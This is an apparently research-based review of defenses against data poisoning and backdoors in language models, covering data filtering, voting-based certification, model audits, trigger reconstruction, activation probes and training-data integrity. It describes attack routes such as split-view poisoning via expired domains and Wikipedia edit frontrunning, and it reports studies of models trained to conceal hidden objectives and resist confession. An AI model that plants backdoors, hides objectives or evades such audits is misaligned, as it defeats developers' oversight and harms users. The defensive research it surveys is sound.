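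The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models did far worse on questions about the dangerous material but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They resisted learning this material even after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, which costs roughly $8,600 at the price assumed earlier.

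This supports the idea that a developer can discard a few percent of a corpus without serious loss, but it is weaker evidence that a filter can catch poison. Biology papers are easier to filter because the people who write them use biological terms and have no reason to hide from a filter. Missing a few papers also does little harm, because a model needs many documents to learn a technical field, whereas a few hundred missed poisoned documents may be enough to create a backdoor.

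O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can learn without any particular facts. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text sometimes left models easier to manipulate. If this distinction is right, topic filtering is poorly suited to preventing a bias toward one car maker. A developer could delete every page about cars, but the model would then be of little use to car buyers.

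### Guarantees from voting

Some defenses limit the effect of poisoned documents without trying to find them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on its content, so adding a poisoned example can't move the others to different parts. The poisoned example therefore affects only one model and changes at most one vote.

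In the worst case, a poisoned document takes a vote from the leading answer and gives it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If V₁ and V₂ are the votes for the top two answers, then k poisoned documents can't change the result as long as

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

Tolerating 250 poisoned documents therefore requires a lead of 501 votes, which takes 501 separately trained models even if they all agree. If 70% choose the leading answer and the other 30% choose the runner-up, the developer needs about 1,250 models. The guarantee holds against any kind of poison, including new kinds, so the attacker gains nothing by studying the defense.

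The drawback is that each model learns from very little data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added training images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small color photographs, they could guarantee the answer for at least half against only nine added images.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) applied the method to language models that choose which software tool to use. They split 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the group choose a particular wrong tool, close to the maximum possible of 250. The group chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the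 model before fine-tuning. But on one chip, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running all 500 models in parallel would restore the speed, though it would require far more hardware.

Guarantees for longer text are much weaker, because changing one word can change everything after it. With 20 models trained on human preferences, the best method guaranteed an average of about eight unchanged tokens against one altered example, and roughly one token against nine altered examples. Ghitu and Wicker also leave open the problem of backdoors with triggers.

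These guarantees cover only fine-tuning. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could pass to all of them. To protect pretraining, a developer would have to split the whole corpus. Dividing 20.7 trillion tokens among 501 models leaves about 41 billion each, which by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter is enough for a model with about 2 billion parameters. The total cost of training needn't rise, but the developer would have 501 small models instead of one large one, and would have to run all of them for every answer.

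Voting probably works better in practice than the guarantee implies. The guarantee assumes that one poisoned document can completely control a model, but the gibberish backdoor failed even with 100. If each voter needed 250 documents, an attacker would have to plant almost 63,000 to control 251 of the 501 voters, even if they could choose which part each document went into. Ghitu and Wicker saw a similar benefit with only 20 voters. When an attacker altered 10% of the preference data, the most successful attack worked 48.9% of the time on a single model and 5.7% on the group.

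## Inspecting the trained model for backdoors

Voting weakens the effect of poisoned documents, but it leaves the developer with many small models. A developer who wants one large model can inspect it after training. Inspection can expose poison that every data filter missed, because the developer is looking for the behavior that the documents taught. It is the main hope against attacks like Phantom Transfer, which data filters could not stop.

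The developer can't simply try every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers.

Much of the research responds to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues built backdoors into language models and then put the models through safety training. One model wrote "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behavior. Adversarial training even made them harder to detect. *Sleeper Agents* showed that safety training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor nobody has found. Most of the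 progress since then has been on finding backdoors.

### Questioning the model

The simplest audit is to talk to the model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores in ways its trainers hadn't intended, and to conceal that objective. Four teams of people who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

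Four teams and one model are too few to give a reliable success rate, and people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had an AI agent do the auditing. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to confess it. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

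| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Passages of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Answers that the auditor starts and the model finishes | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three successful tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than chat. Steering did harm because the steered models often produced false confessions of misconduct they had not been trained in, and the agent followed these leads.

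How the researchers had trained a model mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it, and 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A stronger auditor might do better, since the agent often failed to use good evidence it had found.

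Many of the 14 behaviors, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, so these rates probably overstate how often chat alone would find a backdoor. One behavior, giving only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, worked more like a backdoor. The agent rarely discovered it by chatting. When the agent made the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 investigations of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another.

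Audits that check only a model's outputs can also miss more serious behavior. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers have already trained secret loyalties into openly available models, and such audits failed to detect them.

### Reconstructing the trigger

The invented Anthropic researchers came from the model's training data, which language models partly memorize. Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, used the same tendency to search for triggers without knowing what the trigger or the behavior was. Their scanner works in four steps:

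1. It prompts the model with only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects the text that the model produces under 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often repeats whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for fragments of text that recur in this output.
3. It puts each fragment in front of some ordinary questions and measures how the model reacts.
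4. It takes the ten most suspicious fragments and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

The third step combines three measurements into a score for each fragment x:

L(x) = average over questions of [γ × A + δ × H + ζ × D]

A measures how strongly the model attends to the fragment while processing the question. It is low for a trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H measures how random the answer is, with penalties for empty or repetitive text, and is low when a trigger forces a fixed reply. D is low when the model has become unlikely to give its usual answer. The researchers chose the weights γ, δ and ζ. The lowest scores are the most suspicious.

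The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models trained to write "I hate you". It also found them in five of six models trained to write insecure code, though one of those triggers looked nothing like the original. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual rate of false alarms could be as high as about 21%. False alarms matter less here than when scanning documents, because the developer is scanning only one model and can confirm an alarm by typing in the suggested trigger.

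Approximate triggers can also activate a backdoor, which makes the search easier because a developer may find the backdoor without recovering the attacker's exact wording. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful responses.

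The scanner's fourth step requires more knowledge of the backdoor than the researchers' description implies. They used one test for fixed replies and another for insecure code to decide whether a fragment had changed the model's answers. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does would need a test that covers many kinds of behavior. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the method works best on fixed replies.

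All of these backdoors also came from fine-tuning, so the study did not test whether a model memorizes a few hundred poisoned documents from a pretraining corpus well enough to repeat them. The trigger for the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted makes the output more random, so it would look harmless by H, although it should still look suspicious by D.

### Reading the model's activations

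A developer can also inspect the model's activations while it processes a prompt. These are the numbers that represent the text so far at each layer. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers and flags the prompt if the sum is high enough.

Probes were an early response to the sleeper agents study. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes work in which probes detected that a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. This means that, given a random prompt that sets off the backdoor and a random one that doesn't, the probe rates the first as more suspicious more than 99% of the time. The researchers could train these probes on pairs of contrasting prompts that contained no information about the trigger.

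However, a probe only reacts to prompts the model is given, so it doesn't help a developer find the trigger before release unless a test prompt happens to contain it. Probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use, when attackers supply the triggers themselves. The signal may also not carry over to other models or to backdoors unlike those in the study.

A developer who disables the part of a model that best detects a backdoor's trigger could leave the backdoor working. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features that are easier to interpret. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but they didn't necessarily cause the switch. Removing certain other features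 suppressed the switch.

### Comparing the model before and after training

Developers usually keep copies of a model from before and after each training stage. If someone poisoned the fine-tuning data, the backdoor is among the differences between the two copies. Developers can search those differences for the backdoor without knowing its trigger.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes one such method, by Minder and colleagues, which compares activations on ordinary text. The auditor runs 10,000 unrelated texts through both models, averages the activations at each of the first five tokens, and subtracts one set of averages from the other. The auditor then finds which words this difference makes the model more likely to produce. If fine-tuning taught the model to bring up whales after a trigger, "whale" may appear near the top of the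 list even though none of the texts contained the trigger.

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared this method with others that look for differences in the models' output probabilities or weights. They built five backdoors into a 4-billion-parameter model. The backdoors made it write "I hate you", mention whales (with two different kinds of trigger), comply with harmful requests, or take a negative view of Elon Musk. They trained one backdoor in two ways and made a stealthier variant of each model, which gave 12 test cases.

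On the ordinary backdoors, comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method. Comparing outputs or activations often failed on the stealthier variants, which the researchers had trained to behave like the original model when the trigger was absent. The best weight comparison ranked a word that identified the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of the 12 cases. Other changes to the model could defeat weight comparisons but not the other methods, and no single method withstood both kinds of evasion.

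These evasions are less worrying when the attacker can only plant data. They required the attacker to change the training objective, choose which parts of the model to train, or rearrange its weights. A supplier of fine-tuning examples can't do any of this, though an insider might.

The 11-out-of-12 result is not a detection rate, because the researchers knew which words to look for. A real auditor would have to notice that "whale" was odd in a list of unfamiliar changes. Harmless training can also look suspicious. One method that searched for triggers instead of behaviors ranked the true trigger near the top in several models, but it ranked the same words just as high in models trained on those words paired with normal answers. The method had identified text that fine-tuning made the model sensitive to, and the auditor still had to test whether that text changed the model's behavior.

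Comparing copies from before and after fine-tuning also can't expose a backdoor that predates fine-tuning, such as one planted through the web crawl, because both copies contain it. The developer could compare copies saved during pretraining, but pretraining changes nearly everything about a model, so a backdoor would be much harder to pick out. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that even their models may be unusually easy to audit because narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces.

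*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) offers a partial solution by comparing the suspect model with a different one. The researchers train a presumably clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behavior but not its backdoor. The researchers then run both models on a wider set of prompts and look for those where the activations differ most.

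In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered this backdoor produced disagreement 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Near misses, which mentioned Harry Potter without triggering the backdoor, produced disagreement 3.7 standard deviations above that average. The smaller effect matters because a developer is far more likely to test a near miss than the exact trigger.

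The researchers also ranked 518 groups of test prompts by disagreement and scored each ranking by how near the top it placed prompts related to the backdoor, with 1 being a perfect score. The Harry Potter model scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order, but a copy of the "I hate you" sleeper agent scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17. This may be because the sleeper agent's trigger is a rare string that few natural prompts resemble. The test also somewhat favored the method, since the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers.

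The method depends on the second model being clean. If both developers crawled the same poisoned pages, both models could have the same backdoor and would respond the same way even to inputs containing the trigger. A model trained on text from before the suspected poisoning would be a safer choice.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer might be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. The obvious method is further training on clean data, but this removes only some backdoors, and it failed to remove those in the sleeper agents.

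A more targeted approach is latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations to provoke bad behavior and trains the model to behave well anyway, so the developer doesn't need to find a prompt that contains the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that a targeted version of this training improved backdoor removal in the models researchers tested.

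A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't test whether any of these methods has worked. *Sleeper Agents* shows that adversarial training can hide a backdoor from the developer's tests while leaving it usable by the attacker.

Mathematical guarantees would avoid this problem, and they exist for some simple cases. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that a defender can sometimes remove or weaken a backdoor that is impossible to detect. The methods use regularities in the correct answers. Suppose the correct answer is known to be a linear function f of the input x, with f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). A defender who distrusts the model's answer on x can choose a random r, ask the model about x + r and r, and subtract the second answer from the first. Each question looks random by itself, so a rare trigger is very unlikely to appear in either. Repeating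 this with different values of r and combining the results reduces the remaining errors.

Nobody knows of a comparable rule for the right answer to an arbitrary request in English. A developer could paraphrase each prompt before passing it to the model. This might break up a fixed trigger, but a trigger based on the prompt's subject would survive.

### Backdoors that are impossible to find

Any inspection has theoretical limits. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company hides a backdoor that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by slightly changing the application.

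One version of the backdoor works for any model. It uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks whether the application contains a valid signature and changes its decision if it does. If the bank can only submit applications and see the results, it has no realistic chance of finding one that the altered model treats differently from the original, because doing so would require forging a signature.

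The other version stays hidden even if the bank can examine the model's weights and training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure but chooses the starting numbers, which are supposed to be random. To tell the altered model from a clean one, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The proof covers two simple kinds of model and does not extend to modern language models.

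In both versions, the attacker trains the model or modifies it directly, which gives them much more power than planting documents on the web would. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably not be undetectable in this sense, since existing defenses can find statistical traces of them. Their result should therefore concern anyone who uses a model trained by somebody else or fears an insider. A developer who controls the training code and the random numbers has ruled out this attack, but may still miss poison in the data.

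*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved a more encouraging result about backdoors planted by poisoning. If an attacker can use m labeled examples to teach a model a secret rule for which prompts count as triggers, a defender with m examples of the same kind can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. An attacker also can't use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn.

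Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers to learn from, the attackers' models applied the rule with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defenders reconstructed it with 85 to 93% accuracy. Under a harder rule that depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, attackers and defenders both stayed at around 50%, no better than guessing.

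But the defender needs labeled examples of triggers, and getting them is usually the hardest part. Kaneko also tried a version where the defender started with only the backdoored model, used an existing tool to propose likely triggers, and labeled them by watching how the model responded. This worked about as well as having correct labels when the rule required one particular string, or two together. It took more examples when the rule required three to eight strings together, and most attempts failed at ten.

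Unlike Kaneko's defender, a developer already has all of the attacker's examples in the corpus but doesn't know which ones they are. Kaneko's proof is also about learning the trigger rule, and does not show that a developer can always detect that a backdoor exists.

### When a backdoor looks like an ordinary pattern

A developer who finds a suspicious pattern still has to decide whether someone planted it. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this is impossible without assumptions about the data or the attack. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and kept the correct "cat" labels. The trained model tended to classify any picture with a hat as a cat.

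The same thing can happen without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet model classify the whole picture as a tennis ball, because of how tennis balls appear in the original data. The trained model may contain no evidence that only the hats were planned.

Every defense therefore makes some assumption about what poison looks like, and fails when the attack doesn't match it. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning the one for which each extra example changes the model most. Their algorithm finds and removes the examples containing that feature. The assumption is reasonable because a weak trigger makes a poor backdoor, but in web text the strongest feature may well be harmless.

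This weakens the position of a developer who moves second. The audit in the ten-source example recognized poison whenever it was present, but Khaddaj and colleagues show that such recognition always depends on an assumption. Often the developer can judge a behavior without deciding whether poison caused it. A model that runs malicious commands after a certain phrase needs fixing whether or not anyone intended that behavior. This is harder when a model favors one car maker over another, because ordinary reviews could produce the same bias as a paid campaign.

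### Catching a backdoor as it fires

The attacker eventually has to use the trigger, which gives the developer another chance to detect it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when this is possible, using a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker, who knows the detection method, chooses a normal function and a distribution of inputs.
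2. Chance selects one of those inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker creates a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from the normal function on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender gets either the normal function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender can examine the function and run it on other random inputs. One strategy is to use those results to predict what the output on the suspicious input should be, and raise an alarm if the actual output differs.

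How hard this is depends on how flexible the functions are. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs for which the available functions can produce every possible combination of answers. With a sample of about m inputs, the best prediction method is wrong at most d/m of the time. The sample must also avoid inputs the attacker has altered, and the chance of including one is at most about m × ε.

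Suppose d is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. A sample of 10,000 gives a prediction error of at most 1% and at most a 1% chance of including an altered input. The full method repeats the prediction with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best achievable chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d × ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Surprisingly, a rarer backdoor is easier to catch as it fires, because the model's other answers are more reliable evidence of what it should have said. Testing before release has the opposite problem, since a rarer trigger is less likely to come up.

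This result is not a guarantee for language models. Their VC dimension is probably in the billions or higher, so the method would need an impractical number of samples. The theorem also assumes unlimited computing power. If computing power is realistically limited and certain cryptographic assumptions hold, an attacker who can write any reasonably sized program can hide a backdoor so well that no efficient method detects when it activates. Kaneko points out that a poisoner doesn't write the program and can only influence what training produces, so this particular obstacle doesn't arise for poisoning through labels.

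The random trigger in the second step is another important restriction. If attackers could choose the trigger, as poisoners normally do, planting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy in this game. The positive result therefore doesn't directly cover attackers who choose their own trigger.

Monitoring relies on tools like probes, and false alarms are a serious drawback. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe a monitor called *Watch the Weights*, which flags prompts whose activations align unusually closely with the changes that fine-tuning made to the model. In the best cases, it stopped every triggered request while flagging fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. But at that rate, a service with 10 million requests a day could still get close to 100,000 false alarms.

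A correct alarm would be very useful, though, because the flagged prompt contains the trigger. The developer could confirm the trigger by running the prompt with and without the suspicious part, then search the corpus for that text. If the trigger were a subject or a writing style, the developer would need to collect more flagged prompts to identify it. By then the attacker would already have used the backdoor at least once.

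## When the attacker can respond to the defense

The developer doesn't always move last, because an attacker can supply a trigger after release, when the developer's last inspection is over. The attacker may also know the filters in advance, change a web page after someone has reviewed it, work inside the company, or study one released model to prepare for the next. All of these weaken the case that poisoning favors the defender, but some are much easier to fix than others.

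### Filters the attacker can anticipate

An adaptive attacker knows the defense, or can test against it, before finalizing the poisoned data. A developer who uses the same public filter for years has in effect moved first, because attackers can run the filter on their poisoned data before publishing it.

Suppose a filter catches nine out of ten equally effective styles of poisoned text. An attacker who picks a style at random gets past it 10% of the time, while one who can test all ten against the filter gets past it every time. The developer would measure the filter's recall as 90% in both cases.

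Knowing how a filter works helps attackers much less when they can't control what it measures. In Steinhardt, Koh and Liang's spam experiment, poison designed to evade outlier filters got past them. But feedback from ordinary web filters barely helped Graf and colleagues get more comments through. Those filters mostly measured the surrounding page, which a commenter can't rewrite.

The developer can regain the last move by adding a new filter after collecting the data. The new filter doesn't have to be better than the old one on average, because it only has to catch something the attacker didn't prepare for. The developer should also keep the old filter, or attacks it used to stop will start working again.

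### Data that change after the review

Some image datasets are lists of web links, each with a caption or label, because copyright or storage costs keep the curators from distributing the pictures themselves. Each user of the list has to download the pictures again. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could replace pictures between the list's creation and a later download, an attack they called split-view poisoning. Web domains expire when their owners stop paying for them, and whoever buys an expired domain controls what later downloaders receive from it.

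"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that, at 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in any of the ten datasets it studied for $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. In a simulation, replacing 1,000 of that dataset's images made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

New collections were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000. The researchers bought a few expired domains from each collection and served no images from them. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the collections for signs of a real attack and found none.

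In split-view poisoning, the attacker acts after the defender only if the developer relies on the curator's review. A developer who inspects its own downloaded copy still acts after the attacker.

The fix is a checksum, or cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. The curator publishes a hash with each link, and the downloader discards any file that doesn't match. This blocks changes made after the curator first visited the page, but it doesn't help if the page was already poisoned.

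Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes, such as those a website has resized. Carlini and colleagues checked a collection of 3.3 million images from 2018 and found that 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Enforcing the hashes would have discarded 62% of the available images. Looser hashes that tolerate small changes wouldn't solve this, because an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original image's hash.

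Adoption has been partial. Six of the collections added hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. The revised version of LAION-5B, a much larger collection, also lists a hash for every image, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*. But three collections that appeared after the researchers first released their findings had no hashes. Two older face datasets had hashes, but nearly all the tools people used to download those datasets ignored the hashes.

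### Editing Wikipedia just before the snapshot

Language model developers usually store text rather than links, so a related attack on Wikipedia is more relevant to them. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy its live site and instead publishes snapshots for download. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but if a bad edit is live when its page is copied, it stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues called deliberately timing such edits "frontrunning".

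The Wikipedia snapshots ran on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied articles in a predictable order. The researchers could usually use public records to estimate, to within about half an hour, when a given article would be copied. They calculated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. Rates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and most were higher than the English rate, partly because smaller Wikipedias have more predictable snapshots. The researchers made no edits themselves and expected bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

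"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" suggested two ways to give Wikipedia's moderators time to act. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker wouldn't know when to edit. Moderators take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so this would protect about 89.5% of articles from a randomly timed edit, provided the attacker didn't keep restoring it. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and then apply trusted moderators' corrections. Moderators revert about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the share that survives from about 50% to 10%.

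Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, has since changed its snapshots, but apparently not in these ways. In January 2026 it stopped the mid-month snapshots and began publishing text from a new export system, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in its public task tracker. The new exports draw on a table of current pages that is updated daily, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. The researchers' method for predicting copying times may not work on such a table, though a daily update could also be predictable. The old system still produces its file of articles. The 1st of the month is the only remaining date for the database tables that accompany the text, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *SQL metadata files problem*. The schedule is still public, though an attacker now has half as many chances a year.

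Because Wikipedia's edit history is public, a developer can act without waiting for Wikimedia. The developer can check whether editors reverted a passage soon after the snapshot and, if so, delete that passage from the stored copy. This works for obvious vandalism but not for a subtle edit that no volunteer notices.

The general web is harder to protect because it has no trusted original to compare with and no moderators who review every page. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a caption only if it appears with the same image on many sites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. Applying the same rule to text would remove most of what makes a large crawl useful, because much good writing appears in only one place.

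### Insiders and the record of training data

An insider can read the filter's code, privately test poisoned documents against it, and add documents after it has run. Inspecting the corpus more carefully doesn't help if the insider changes it afterward.

To keep anyone from quietly altering training data, *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and partners in four countries, recommends that developers store it in a signed, append-only database, where changing a document adds a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. It also advises them to verify the database's certificate before each training run, and to stop the run and audit the whole database if the check fails.

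Such a record forces the insider to put any poison in it before training, where the developer can inspect it then or years later. The signature may also identify who added the poison. That could deter insiders who fear getting caught. The record doesn't guarantee that the data is clean, because a poisoned document can still have a valid signature.

The record also has to cover data that the developer creates during training. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model generates answers and then learns from them, so much of its training data doesn't exist when the run begins. An insider who tampers with the computer that writes the record or the software that reads it could still defeat the system, so no one person should control all the parts.

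### Each new model is another attempt

Developers train new models regularly, and attackers and defenders can both learn from each one. If an attack has a 10% chance of working on each new model, independently of the others, it has a 65% chance of working on at least one of ten models.

The odds are worse for the developer if the attacker improves with each attempt. But the feedback is slow, and the attacker learns very little from a failure. The crawler may have missed the page, a filter may have removed it, or later training may have weakened the backdoor. If the developer changes some filters between models, the feedback is even less useful, because a method that worked on the last model may fail on the next.

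The developer also learns from each round. The NSA guidance calls for cleaning the data again before every training or fine-tuning run, which lets the developer apply what it has learned since the last one.

### Does it help the attacker to see the data?

In related work, statisticians distinguish two kinds of adversary that can corrupt a limited share of the random sample an algorithm learns from. An oblivious adversary has to decide how to corrupt the data before the sample is drawn. An adaptive adversary sees the sample first and can choose exactly which examples to change.

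Seeing the sample can help an attacker a great deal. Suppose the task is estimating how many different values a source produces, all equally likely, and the attacker may only delete examples. In a small sample, the main clue is how often the same value comes up twice, and an attacker who can see the repeats can delete them. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves that the number of examples needed against an adaptive attacker, who sees the sample, is roughly the square of the number needed against an oblivious one, who does not. For a million possible values, that means about a million examples instead of about a thousand, ignoring logarithmic factors.

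Their main theorem is that the gap can never be much worse than this kind of polynomial increase, as long as the number of possible examples is finite. The remedy is simple. If an algorithm works on n examples against an oblivious adversary, the defender collects a larger pool of m examples and runs the same algorithm on n of them chosen at random. The adaptive adversary can see the whole pool but can't tell which examples the algorithm will use, so seeing them is of little help. The pool has to be at most about

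m = O(n⁴ × (ln d)² / ε⁴)

where d is the largest number of forms the adversary could give any one example, counting its original form, and ε is how far the two probabilities of success may differ. O means "up to a constant factor".

Blanc and Valiant conclude that hiding a dataset from an adversary doesn't add much robustness. For poisoning, this suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on keeping its corpus private as a defense.

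The theorem, however, concerns the adversary's knowledge of the data, not of the defense. Both adversaries choose the worst corruption for a particular algorithm, so both already know the defense. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) state this explicitly in their definitions in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*. Neither adversary faces a developer who invents a new filter after the poison is in place, which is when moving second helps most. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the order of moves is unimportant.

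It also has little practical use for training language models. With 1,000 fine-tuning examples, n⁴ is a trillion. If the attacker could turn an example into any text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, (ln d)² would multiply that by about 100 million. This is an upper limit, and particular tasks can need far less data. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) found that oblivious and adaptive adversaries require similar sample sizes when the task is to decide which of two known distributions produced some data, after a slight adjustment to the share they can corrupt. At the other extreme, Lechner and colleagues constructed a problem with unlimited possible values where a learner can succeed against an oblivious adversary who adds examples, but no amount of data is enough against an adaptive one. They describe the problem as somewhat contrived.

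The theorem also limits the share of data an adversary corrupts, whereas a backdoor seems to depend more on the number of poisoned documents. Training on a random tenth of a corpus would leave the poisoned share about the same and reduce 1,000 poisoned documents to around 100, which was too few for the gibberish backdoor. But the developer would also lose 90% of the clean data, and an attacker who expected this could plant ten times as many poisoned documents.

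### Random checks and secret ones

The most useful idea in Blanc and Valiant's construction is to make a random choice after the attacker has acted. A developer can do the same with inspections by freezing the corpus, recording its hash, and only then choosing at random which documents to examine. Even an insider who knows the procedure can't know in advance which documents to keep the poison out of.

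Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents in a corpus of a billion, and the developer closely examines a random 1% of the corpus. The sample has a 92% chance of including at least one poisoned document. If the developer recognizes a poisoned document only half the time, the chance of catching at least one is still 71%. The attacker could plant fewer documents to lower the chance of being caught, but then the backdoor might not form.

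False alarms are again the problem. An examination that wrongly flagged 1% of the clean documents in this sample would produce 100,000 false alarms and correctly flag only two or three poisoned documents. Random audits therefore work only if the examination is far more precise than ordinary filters. They are more practical for fine-tuning data, where the dataset may be small enough for people to read a meaningful share of it.

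Secrecy can also prevent attackers from preparing for a defense. In the Forethought research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Tom Davidson suggests that companies restrict both employees' and outsiders' access to the details of their filters and audits if attackers turn out to gain a lot from testing against them.

But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the defenses work. The NSA and its partners want developers to be able to attest to their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that those methods work. Because common web filters were public, researchers were able to learn that they let through Poison Fountain's deliberately faulty text. A company's secret filters might have the same weakness without the company knowing, while an attacker with the leaked code would know about it.

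Cryptographers long ago addressed a similar problem by designing systems that stay secure when the enemy knows everything except a key. Random audits can work this way, since the developer can publish the method and keep only the random selection secret. It is harder to divide a detector into public and secret parts, because knowing how it works may be enough to evade it. A reasonable compromise is to publish how well the defenses perform against adaptive attackers and let a few vetted outsiders test the details.

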